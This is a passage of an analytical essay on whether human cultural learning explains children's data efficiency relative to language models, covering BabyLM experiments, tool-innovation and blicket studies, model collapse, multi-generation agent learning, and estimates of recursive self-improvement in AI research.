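| BabyLM's mixture of sources | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

The real conversations gave no advantage in grammar and produced the worst meaning scores for both models. Ordering them from the youngest child to the oldest did not help either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on grammar with that order, 77.6% with the reverse order, and 76.9% with a random order. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation hurt performance somewhat, especially on word meaning, which suggests that a coherent exchange carries information that isolated sentences lack.

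Feng and colleagues infer that children's advantage comes from how they learn, not from better data. That is the most natural reading, but the models learned only from transcripts, which leave out the speaker's tone, gestures and the objects in view. Speech to toddlers depends on these more than an encyclopedia does.

Child-directed speech has shown no reliable advantage in other comparisons either. In one that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations or of Wikipedia. In another, a mixture designed to resemble children's input did better than Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites similarly inconsistent results for English, French and German.

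Some children's input might still be better than others'. For *Baby Scale* (March 2026), Feng, Tan and Frank used recordings from head cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 word fragments per family and totaled 2.8 million. The researchers trained models on the transcripts alone, using each family separately, mixtures, and the whole collection, and repeated each run five times.

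GPT-2 averaged 55.2% on Zorro, a grammar test, when trained on data from a single family. It scored 58.1% with the largest family's data and 67.1% with data from all the families. Mixing data from several families without increasing the amount of text did not consistently help, with scores between 56.6% and 59.6%. On a test of everyday knowledge, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

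The researchers then looked for properties of the transcripts that predicted which models would do well. The best predictors included how strongly neighbouring words were associated, how varied the sequences of parts of speech were, and how much the child and the caregivers said. These findings are tentative, because the researchers compared 175 properties across only 25 training sets, and several of the leading properties mainly measure quantity. On training sets held back from the analysis, the properties explained about two-thirds of the variation in grammar scores for one version of GPT-2, but for both versions of GPT-BERT the predictions were worse than assuming an average score.

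The study also found that the models' word probabilities were related to the age at which children learned each word, but predicted that age no better than how often the word occurred. The 2.8 million fragments amount to less than three months' speech in a talkative home, so the experiment could not show what a model would learn from three years of such input.

### A better way of learning

Changing the model has produced clearer gains than changing the text it learns from. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison, ELC-BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, scored 80% on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% after training on 100 million.

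The comparison somewhat favours the better learner, because early BabyLM contests let entrants train models on the same text without limiting the number of passes. The best-scoring version of GPT-BERT also took a third of its text from a collection written by a larger model. Since 2025, the contest has in most cases limited entrants to ten passes through their text. Under those rules, the organisers' GPT-2 scores 65.2% on BLiMP with 10 million words and a version of GPT-BERT scores 71.7%, according to a July 2026 leaderboard reported in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). A model with only 12 million parameters, which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, scores 71.2%.

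*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by early May, the best English score in the 2026 contest's multilingual category was 80.8%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. General knowledge is harder to acquire from so little text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score on the test of everyday knowledge in the 100-million-word category, 59.5%, against 50% for guessing. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human amounts of text, but not yet in a way that children plausibly could.

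Children may also do far more computation per word than language models do. Cotra's figure for the brain implies that a child performs about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of five, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word if the child hears 60 million words. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word fragment, several thousand times less. Most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with language, but some of it may consist of going over what people said earlier.

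If extra computation fully explained children's advantage, developers could close the gap by using more compute on the same text. BabyLM entries in 2024 did improve with more training passes over the text. But in 2025, after the organisers limited the number of passes, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and performance in the text-only categories. Children may therefore use the extra computation in a way that nobody has yet copied.

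An inborn learning method would be inherited genetically. Heyes's work suggests that genetic and cultural inheritance are less neatly divided, because children may acquire some of their ways of learning from other people.

### Whether inherited culture explains the gap

The experiments with children's conversations count against the simplest cultural explanation, because a model trained on the same words a child hears, in the same order, can still learn much less. The remaining explanations are that the child is a better learner or that the transcripts omit something important.

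Some of what word counts omit is cultural, such as picture books, naming games and the habit of correcting a child's mistakes. Language itself is also inherited, and iterated learning experiments suggest that it has adapted to human learners. If so, a model with different biases would find the same language harder to learn, and culture would explain part of the gap between child and model even if both received identical words.

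Chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire human language, so words, sights and company are not enough unless the learner is suited to learning language. This doesn't explain why a model needs more text than a child, because models may also lack abilities that children share with chimpanzees.

The data gap is therefore poor evidence for the cultural niche account's claim that inherited knowledge explains most of human capability. It does suggest that children are exceptionally good at absorbing knowledge. This fits the cultural account, but Pinker could equally see it as a sign of superior reasoning.

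### What the gap means for AGI

If developers can buy enough data, inefficient learning makes AGI more expensive but does not prevent it. Developers have already paid this extra cost to teach models grammar and a great deal of general knowledge. They can also train a model once and copy it, whereas every child has to learn these things from scratch.

The gap matters more where data is scarce. Frank warns that developers may run out of high-quality text. Little has been written about many skills, and a new employee may learn how an office works from a few weeks of conversation. Suppose an apprentice hears 5 million words while learning a trade. A model starting from scratch that needed 10,000 times as many would need 50 billion, which few trades could supply. A model that already knows a lot would need less new text, just as an adult apprentice needs less than a baby. How well models can keep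 learning after deployment is a separate problem.

Developers can also generate data. Conversations written by GPT-4 trained small models at least as well as real ones did, but GPT-4 had first learned from an enormous amount of human text. In mathematics and programming, a system can generate attempts and check them automatically. When each answer requires an experiment, a system that needs many more examples than a person does would be at a serious disadvantage.

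Children learn language from fewer than 100 million words, so learning from that little data is physically possible. If developers found a comparable method, the shortage of text would matter much less, and Cotra's lifetime anchor would become more plausible. But the fact that evolution produced such a method does not show how long people would take to find one.

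## What language models inherit from human culture

Even if language models learn inefficiently, their training text contains much of what people took thousands of years to work out. The optimistic argument about AGI relies on this. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, compares pretraining to learning by imitation. It argues that a learner with nothing left to imitate has to go back to trial and error, as people do when they reach the limit of their culture's knowledge.

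### Pretraining compared with cultural learning

A girl learning to prepare bitter manioc copies what others do, such as how finely they grate the root, while a language model learns to predict the sentences in a text that describes the method. Because the order of the steps helps to predict the next word, the model may learn to give the whole recipe, but only as far as somebody has described it.

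A girl learns a skill from her mother and perhaps from a neighbour with a good reputation. In Henrich's model, skill accumulates because everyone copies the most skilled person. Pretraining does not select for skill in this way. A writer's influence depends on how much of their text developers include, so if nine pages repeat a mistake and one corrects it, the model usually learns to predict the mistake. Some selection happens earlier, when editors reject bad work and developers filter out poor text. A model can also learn to tell a careful textbook from a careless post, and a suitable prompt can then get it to draw on the textbook.

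The feedback that people and language models receive differs even more. An archer whose bow breaks learns that something was wrong with it. Pretraining corrects a model only by comparing its predictions with the text, so predicting a false statement that appears in the text counts as correct. Developers later train models on people's ratings of their answers, but raters mostly pass on what they already believe.

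Text also leaves out much of what a child or an apprentice would learn, including the manual control gained by practising a craft such as stone knapping. Like transcripts of children's conversations, it lacks gesture and tone of voice. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that models also learn mainly from what adults write for other adults. Failed attempts often go unrecorded. Nobody wrote down the worse ways of preparing manioc, and scientists publish their successes more readily than their failures. The reasons for a practice may be missing because the people who followed it never knew them, but a model may still learn them from later writing, such as chemists' work on the cyanide in manioc.

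These omissions matter less in mathematics and programming, where people do much of their work in writing. Programmers even post their broken code and discuss how to fix it.

### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think language models, like writing, print and libraries, are a means of passing on knowledge, not agents that acquire it (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*). They distinguish transmission, which spreads ideas whether or not they are true, from perception, experiment and theory, which test ideas against the world. An imitator can still generalise a little. For example, someone who has seen a short ladder reach a shelf can infer that a longer one will reach a higher shelf. Gopnik and her colleagues reserve "innovation" for inferences that go well beyond what people already know.

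Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare large models with markets. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without understanding how the product is made. A model summarizes text in a similar way, so someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is relying on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. They accept that an artificial system could one day learn about the world as people do, but in 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from it. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi have since repeated the main claim in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as future self-motivated agents.

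The comparison correctly describes where the models' knowledge comes from, but not what they can do with it. A model can sometimes combine information from two books to answer a question that neither addresses, which a library cannot do. Yiu and colleagues therefore tested whether models could find solutions that were unlikely to be in their training text.

### Choosing an unusual tool

Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models problems in which they had to achieve a goal without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. In a separate question, they had to choose the object that went best with a compass. The table gives the percentage of expected answers.

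| Participants | Object that goes with the usual tool | Object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) object that GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, yet nobody concluded that children struggle with tool innovation.

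The researchers wrote 20 new problems, so that models could not have seen the answers, and included two misleading objects in each. In their second experiment, adults scored 88.2%. GPT-4o, a later model, scored 81.3%, or 86.0% when the prompt asked it to evaluate each object before choosing. With nine objects to choose from instead of four, adults scored 79.1% and GPT-4o 71.0%.

GPT-4o identified that a swimming cap can hold water in as well as keep it out. But it did very badly when it had to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Most people chose a ruler, while GPT-4o tended to choose a peeler because it rated the ruler as too blunt. People learn how easily a cucumber gives way by handling one, but few people write about it. *CreativityBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in ten newer models, which often picked a plausible object but could not identify the right part of it or explain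 the physics.

All these problems are easier than inventing a tool from nothing. *Lomekwi* (2026) cites evidence that children are able to use a demonstrated tool years before they can invent an equivalent one.

### Discovering how a machine works

The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs two. Because the machine and the word are invented, participants cannot rely on what others have taught them. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying different blocks. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's trials to several models, including ChatGPT and PaLM. They report that the models failed to infer the rule, but do not give the models' scores.

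That comparison was unfair to the models, because the children had chosen their own trials. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) found that when the machine needed two objects together, 69% of adults who ran their own trials identified both, compared with 45% of adults who watched someone else's.

Samiei and colleagues also let six models choose their own trials with four objects. The table shows how often participants found both the right objects and the right rule.

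| Participants | Two objects needed together | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

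GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it scored below the best people on the harder rule, but they had selected those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. Most of the other models did much worse on the harder rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study that found the same pattern, which also resembles a known bias in human adults.

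Models may also have become familiar with this kind of puzzle. Yiu and colleagues found that some models cited the researchers' own blicket papers when they answered. Samiei and colleagues renamed the objects "nexioms", but this left the puzzle's structure visible. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically marked training tasks, includes a blicket puzzle. GPT-5's score therefore shows that a language model can do this kind of experiment, but not that it learned how from ordinary text.

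### How an imitator can beat its teachers

A system trained only to imitate people can outperform the best of them when they make different mistakes. Suppose five chess players each choose the wrong move in a different fifth of all positions, so each is right 80% of the time. A model that reproduces their moves in the same proportions is also right 80% of the time. But a model that always plays the most common choice is always right, because four of the five players choose the right move in every position.

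Developers can switch between these two ways of playing with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Near zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess model could outplay the people whose games it learned from. They trained one model on online games between players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games between players rated no higher than 1300. The models saw only the moves and results, not the rules. At a sampling temperature near zero, both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably because weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder.

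A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in their moves, which suggests that they shared more of their mistakes. Voting cannot correct an error that most voters share. It also works best the first time, since a model trained on the first model's games would have few random errors left to remove. In Henrich's model, by contrast, each generation can build on the last one's luckiest result.

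Zhang and colleagues say their experiment provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A model that imitates people can also surpass any one of its sources in breadth, because no person has read as much law and chemistry as a large model has. Farrell and colleagues think this breadth could help scientists find connections that no individual would notice. Such a connection might be new to everyone, even if both of the ideas it links were already in print.

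### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, can add knowledge that nobody has written down. If a model proves a certain theorem once in 1,000 attempts, developers can have it make 10,000 attempts, check them all with a program, and train the model so that the ten or so successful approaches become more likely. The program identifies which attempts work, and that information was not in the training text.

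This method needs occasional successes to build on. If each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Pretraining helps even with discovering new things, because it makes early successes common enough to find.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another 100 million through trial and error with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, present it as an early example of how AI will progress once human data runs out. Their argument has three steps:

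1. Developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system.
2. New theorems and technologies are not in that data, because nobody has discovered them yet.
3. A system that learns from its own actions can keep generating new data, and the data improves as the system does.

Silver and Sutton also want a system's rewards to come from the consequences of its actions, such as a patient's heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. If a human judge decides the rewards, the system cannot discover a good strategy that the judge does not recognize. They add that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. It would have had to make predictions and test them to overturn that explanation.

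The second step is the strongest. The first is less certain, because better methods can learn more from the same text, as the BabyLM contests show. The third depends on how easily a system can get experience. *Limits to Learning* points out that a computer can play unlimited games of Go against itself, but that no such perfect simulation exists for most of the world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems mastered games without progressing to open-ended problems. Simple measurements can also be poor goals, since a sedative lowers heart rate without improving health. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the reward, which brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to avoid.

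### Results beyond the training text in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can now go beyond what people have written, because others can check the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the original problems, though Epoch AI withheld others. The mathematicians already knew the answers, so a high score shows skill at unfamiliar problems but adds nothing to human knowledge.

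A successful literature search can be mistaken for a discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it is what Gopnik would expect of a cultural technology.

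OpenAI made a much larger claim in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), when it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For these, a reader need only confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the other results could contain errors. Even if many of those are wrong, a modest number of new, verified theorems would show that the model can add to what people know.

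ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the blicket test. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

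The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one shows what Astra can do with better support, which also matters because people take notes too. Either score makes it hard to argue that all AI systems are very far from learning about an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. But these environments are games, where a failed attempt has minor consequences and the result is immediate.

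Evidence from experimental science is weaker. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in the New York Times. If so, Claude started from unpublished human work, and its contribution could have been anything from a decisive idea to a good summary.

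### What had to come from other training

Pretraining gives models fluent language and much of the knowledge that people have written down, including many methods of reasoning. No developer had to rediscover calculus to build a model that can use it. This supports the optimistic argument's premise that machines can absorb much of human culture directly.

The stronger performances required more than imitation. Developers also used reinforcement learning to make models better at long problems, and gave them ways to act and see the results. Yiu and colleagues claimed that large-scale text may not be enough, and they could therefore be right about pretraining, even though later systems have passed tests like theirs. The 2026 scores come from finished systems, so we can't tell from them how much each stage of training contributed.

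Models have inherited much less of the practical skill that people pass on by working together. If nobody has written a skill down, a model has to learn it from demonstrations or its own attempts.

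## Whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge across generations

An AI system that proves a new theorem adds to human knowledge, but cumulative culture also requires someone or something to sort good results from bad ones and pass them on accurately, and later systems to build on them. At present, people do much of this work for AI systems. Researchers have tried to get artificial agents, programs that act in a simulated world, to do more of it themselves, starting with learning from a demonstrator.

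### Following and remembering

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a DeepMind team put an agent in unfamiliar landscapes containing coloured spheres. The agent earned a point for each sphere it reached in the right order and lost one for each mistake. Nothing in the landscape revealed the order, and with five spheres a random guess would be right one time in 12. The agent could find the order by trial and error or by following an expert that already knew it.

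The agent was rewarded only for its own score, not for copying, and it never trained on recordings of people. The team then fixed its parameters and tested it in new landscapes with an expert that retraced a person's route. On the team's scale, 0 means the agent ignores the expert, 0.75 means it follows perfectly but remembers nothing, and 1 means it also keeps to the route after the expert disappears. On open ground with four spheres, the agent reached 0.85. Either direction around the spheres earned the same reward, and the agent consistently chose the one the expert had shown.

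The team removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. Agents could not solve the task even partly if they had no memory, no expert to watch, or no extra training signal that made them track the expert's position. If the expert stayed throughout training, agents learned to follow but not to remember. Training also had to include varied landscapes that became harder as the agent improved. Agents that trained on a single simple landscape hardly learned to cope with complex ones.

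In a small, flat world of constant difficulty, an agent learned first to follow an expert, then to remember what the expert did, and finally to manage alone by trying different sequences until one worked. Agents that had not first learned socially did not experiment in this way. An ability that looks individual can therefore depend on earlier social learning.

The results also give some support to Heyes's idea that imitation is a learned gadget, which the team adopted as its hypothesis. General trial-and-error learning produced copying as long as something directed the agent's attention to others, as an inborn interest in faces might do for babies. But the agent copied a route, which is much simpler than a technique. It also forgot the order when the episode ended, and no other agent learned from it, so no knowledge accumulated.

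### Improvement over several generations

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, let agents learn from a line of predecessors in three tasks. In the first, an agent guesses a hidden sequence of digits. In the second, it crosses a small grid to reach goals in a hidden order, seeing only the cells just in front of it. In the third, the travelling salesperson task, it looks for a short route through cities without seeing all their positions.

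Each new agent could watch the best member of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. Cook and colleagues compared these agents with a single agent that had as much experience as all the generations combined.

In one version, the agents' weights stayed fixed after an initial round of training. The agents learned each new sequence or map within a single episode, using only their short-term internal state, and the next generation watched what they did. Agents learning across generations outperformed lone learners on all three tasks.

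The initial training used a demonstrator that made mistakes. If the demonstrator was too accurate, agents relied on it and did not learn to explore, but if it was too random, they did not learn to make use of others. On the digit task, later generations surpassed the demonstrator.

In the other version, each generation trained new weights from scratch while it could watch the previous one. On the digit task, one generation of accumulation was enough to beat a lone agent that had trained for as long as five generations. The salesperson task took two generations, with little improvement after that. On the grid, successive generations beat a lone agent that had trained for as long as four generations.

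This is partly because a lone agent tends to settle into early habits. A newcomer has no such habits, like the naive pigeons that straightened their partners' routes. Resetting part of a lone agent's network also helped, but agents that combined resetting with learning from predecessors did best, so the gain did not come only from a fresh start.

The comparison may slightly favour the generations. Cook and colleagues counted one agent's experience per generation, but each generation had several members, and in the main experiments the researchers chose the best one for the next generation to watch. The digit and salesperson tasks also have a best possible answer, so the agents improved repeatedly but did not achieve the open-ended accumulation found in human technology.

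### Whether agents can supply each other with new data

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that other agents can keep knowledge accumulating. Like Silver and Sutton, they think existing data limits what a system can learn, and that a system can get more by acting. But in a small, unchanging world, an agent soon repeats whatever works and learns nothing more.

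Other agents change the environment an agent learns from. A beginner who plays chess only against a grandmaster never wins, so the beginner can't tell from the results which moves were better. Against an equal, the beginner sometimes wins, and as both players improve, they give each other harder problems. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think competition for resources, lasting relationships and cultural transmission could have similar effects, and they propose combining them.

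They acknowledge that each mechanism has had only partial success. In two-player contests, skilled agents tend to end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Social learning can also undermine itself if inventing takes a lot of effort and imitating takes little, which is the problem behind Rogers' paradox.

Another difficulty is that agents that interact only with each other mostly produce information about each other. That is enough for chess, but they could discuss manioc indefinitely without discovering how much cyanide is left in it. To learn about the world, at least some agents have to test their ideas against it.

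### How language models pass on knowledge

Copying a trained model preserves everything it has learned but adds nothing new. A model with a different design usually cannot use the old weights, so developers often use distillation, training the new model to reproduce an older model's answers or the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

Developers can also have a model generate answers, discard the bad ones and train the next model on the rest. Suppose 60% of the model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted answers will then be right, so the next model trains on better answers than the previous one gave on average. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the model, it will accept those wrong answers and the next model will learn from them.

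Agents can also leave notes or working code for others to use. Among the methods that developers call self-improvement, *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* distinguishes systems that revise an answer while working on it from those that train on their own output or rewrite their own code. Revising an answer leaves nothing for a successor to use unless somebody stores the result.

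The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI research problem and shared findings in a common forum. They were scored on how much of a performance gap they closed, and they closed 97% of it, compared with 23% for two human researchers. To find out how much the forum contributed, researchers would also have to run the same nine agents without it.

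More sharing does not always help agents accumulate knowledge. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite work by Nisioti and colleagues in which artificial agents made the most progress on inventions that build on earlier ones when their patterns of communication kept changing. This resembles Derex and Boyd's finding about partially connected groups of people.

### Model collapse

If each model trains only on text the previous one generated, rare knowledge disappears. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call model collapse, with several kinds of model in a 2024 paper. Unusual cases vanished first, and eventually the output bore little resemblance to the original data.

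This can happen even if models reproduce every fact at the right frequency on average. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, the first model's text will omit the fact about 37% of the time. Once the fact is missing, no later model can learn it. After ten generations, it will have disappeared about 84% of the time. A small community can lose a useful tool by chance in the same way. Copying common knowledge accurately does not prevent this loss.

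Later research found two ways to avoid collapse. One is to add each model's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can keep errors within limits. In the example, every new model would still have the original sentence to learn from. People can likewise return to an old book after several generations have misremembered what it says.

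The other way to prevent collapse is to check the output. In another 2024 paper, Elvis Dohmatob, Julia Kempe and colleagues found that imperfect checkers can do this, provided they are good enough at selecting useful examples. Keeping the original data only prevents loss, but a checker can also help a model improve because it adds information about which answers are right. However, a checker cannot restore a fact that no longer appears in any answer. Developers therefore have good reason to use both methods, and collapse is mainly a danger when they use neither.

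### What a model learns in conversation

Kulveit's objection that models do not retain what they learn in conversation applies to most deployed language models. Their weights normally stay the same, so when a conversation ends, the model loses whatever it worked out unless somebody saves the result.

That does not rule out accumulation, since human culture also preserves only part of what individuals learn. Cook and colleagues' agents improved over generations even when their weights stayed fixed, because each generation could observe the previous one. For language models, saved notes can serve the same purpose.

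However, notes are a limited substitute for lasting memory, because a model has to find the right note and can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Similarly, DeepMind's agent could follow the expert through the largest and most cluttered landscapes but could not remember the route, and the team suggested that it might need a larger memory. Notes may also be as poor a substitute for practice as spoken instructions are in stone knapping, so a model may need training to become good at something it can already describe.

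Developers can close this gap by training the next model on what earlier models learned in conversations with users. They would have to choose which conversations to use, since users also make mistakes and may not want a company to keep what they wrote.

### AI systems in AI research

Models contribute most directly to their successors through AI research, which Pope named as one way a fast takeoff could happen. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The figure was below 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now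 leads a quarter of work* reports that it was still only 1% in March. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

The share of work that Claude leads has risen steeply, but it does not measure how fast research advances. Claude might lead the easiest quarter of the work or the quarter that matters most. Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, outside evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

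People also still do much of the selection. The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Producing more variants helps only a little if nobody has time to find the good ones.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution to AI research would be enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements, but those improvements may also become harder to find. If the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

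They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On their estimates, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. In the past, research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must therefore roughly triple research effort, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

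The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, each point would add only about 4%.

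The threshold is also uncertain. If research effort had been growing fivefold a year, each point would have to add about 23%. Fivefold growth could be closer to the actual rate now, since OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

AI can still speed up research below the threshold, but the extra speed would fade unless companies kept adding researchers and computing power. The 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful to researchers, so the latest points may be worth considerably more. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list possible bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

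Each round of even a strong feedback loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that capability can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round takes quickly shrinks towards zero. Training and testing a new model currently takes weeks or months. Agents can read each other's notes within seconds, but a model with fixed weights can improve only as far as its existing abilities let it use those notes.
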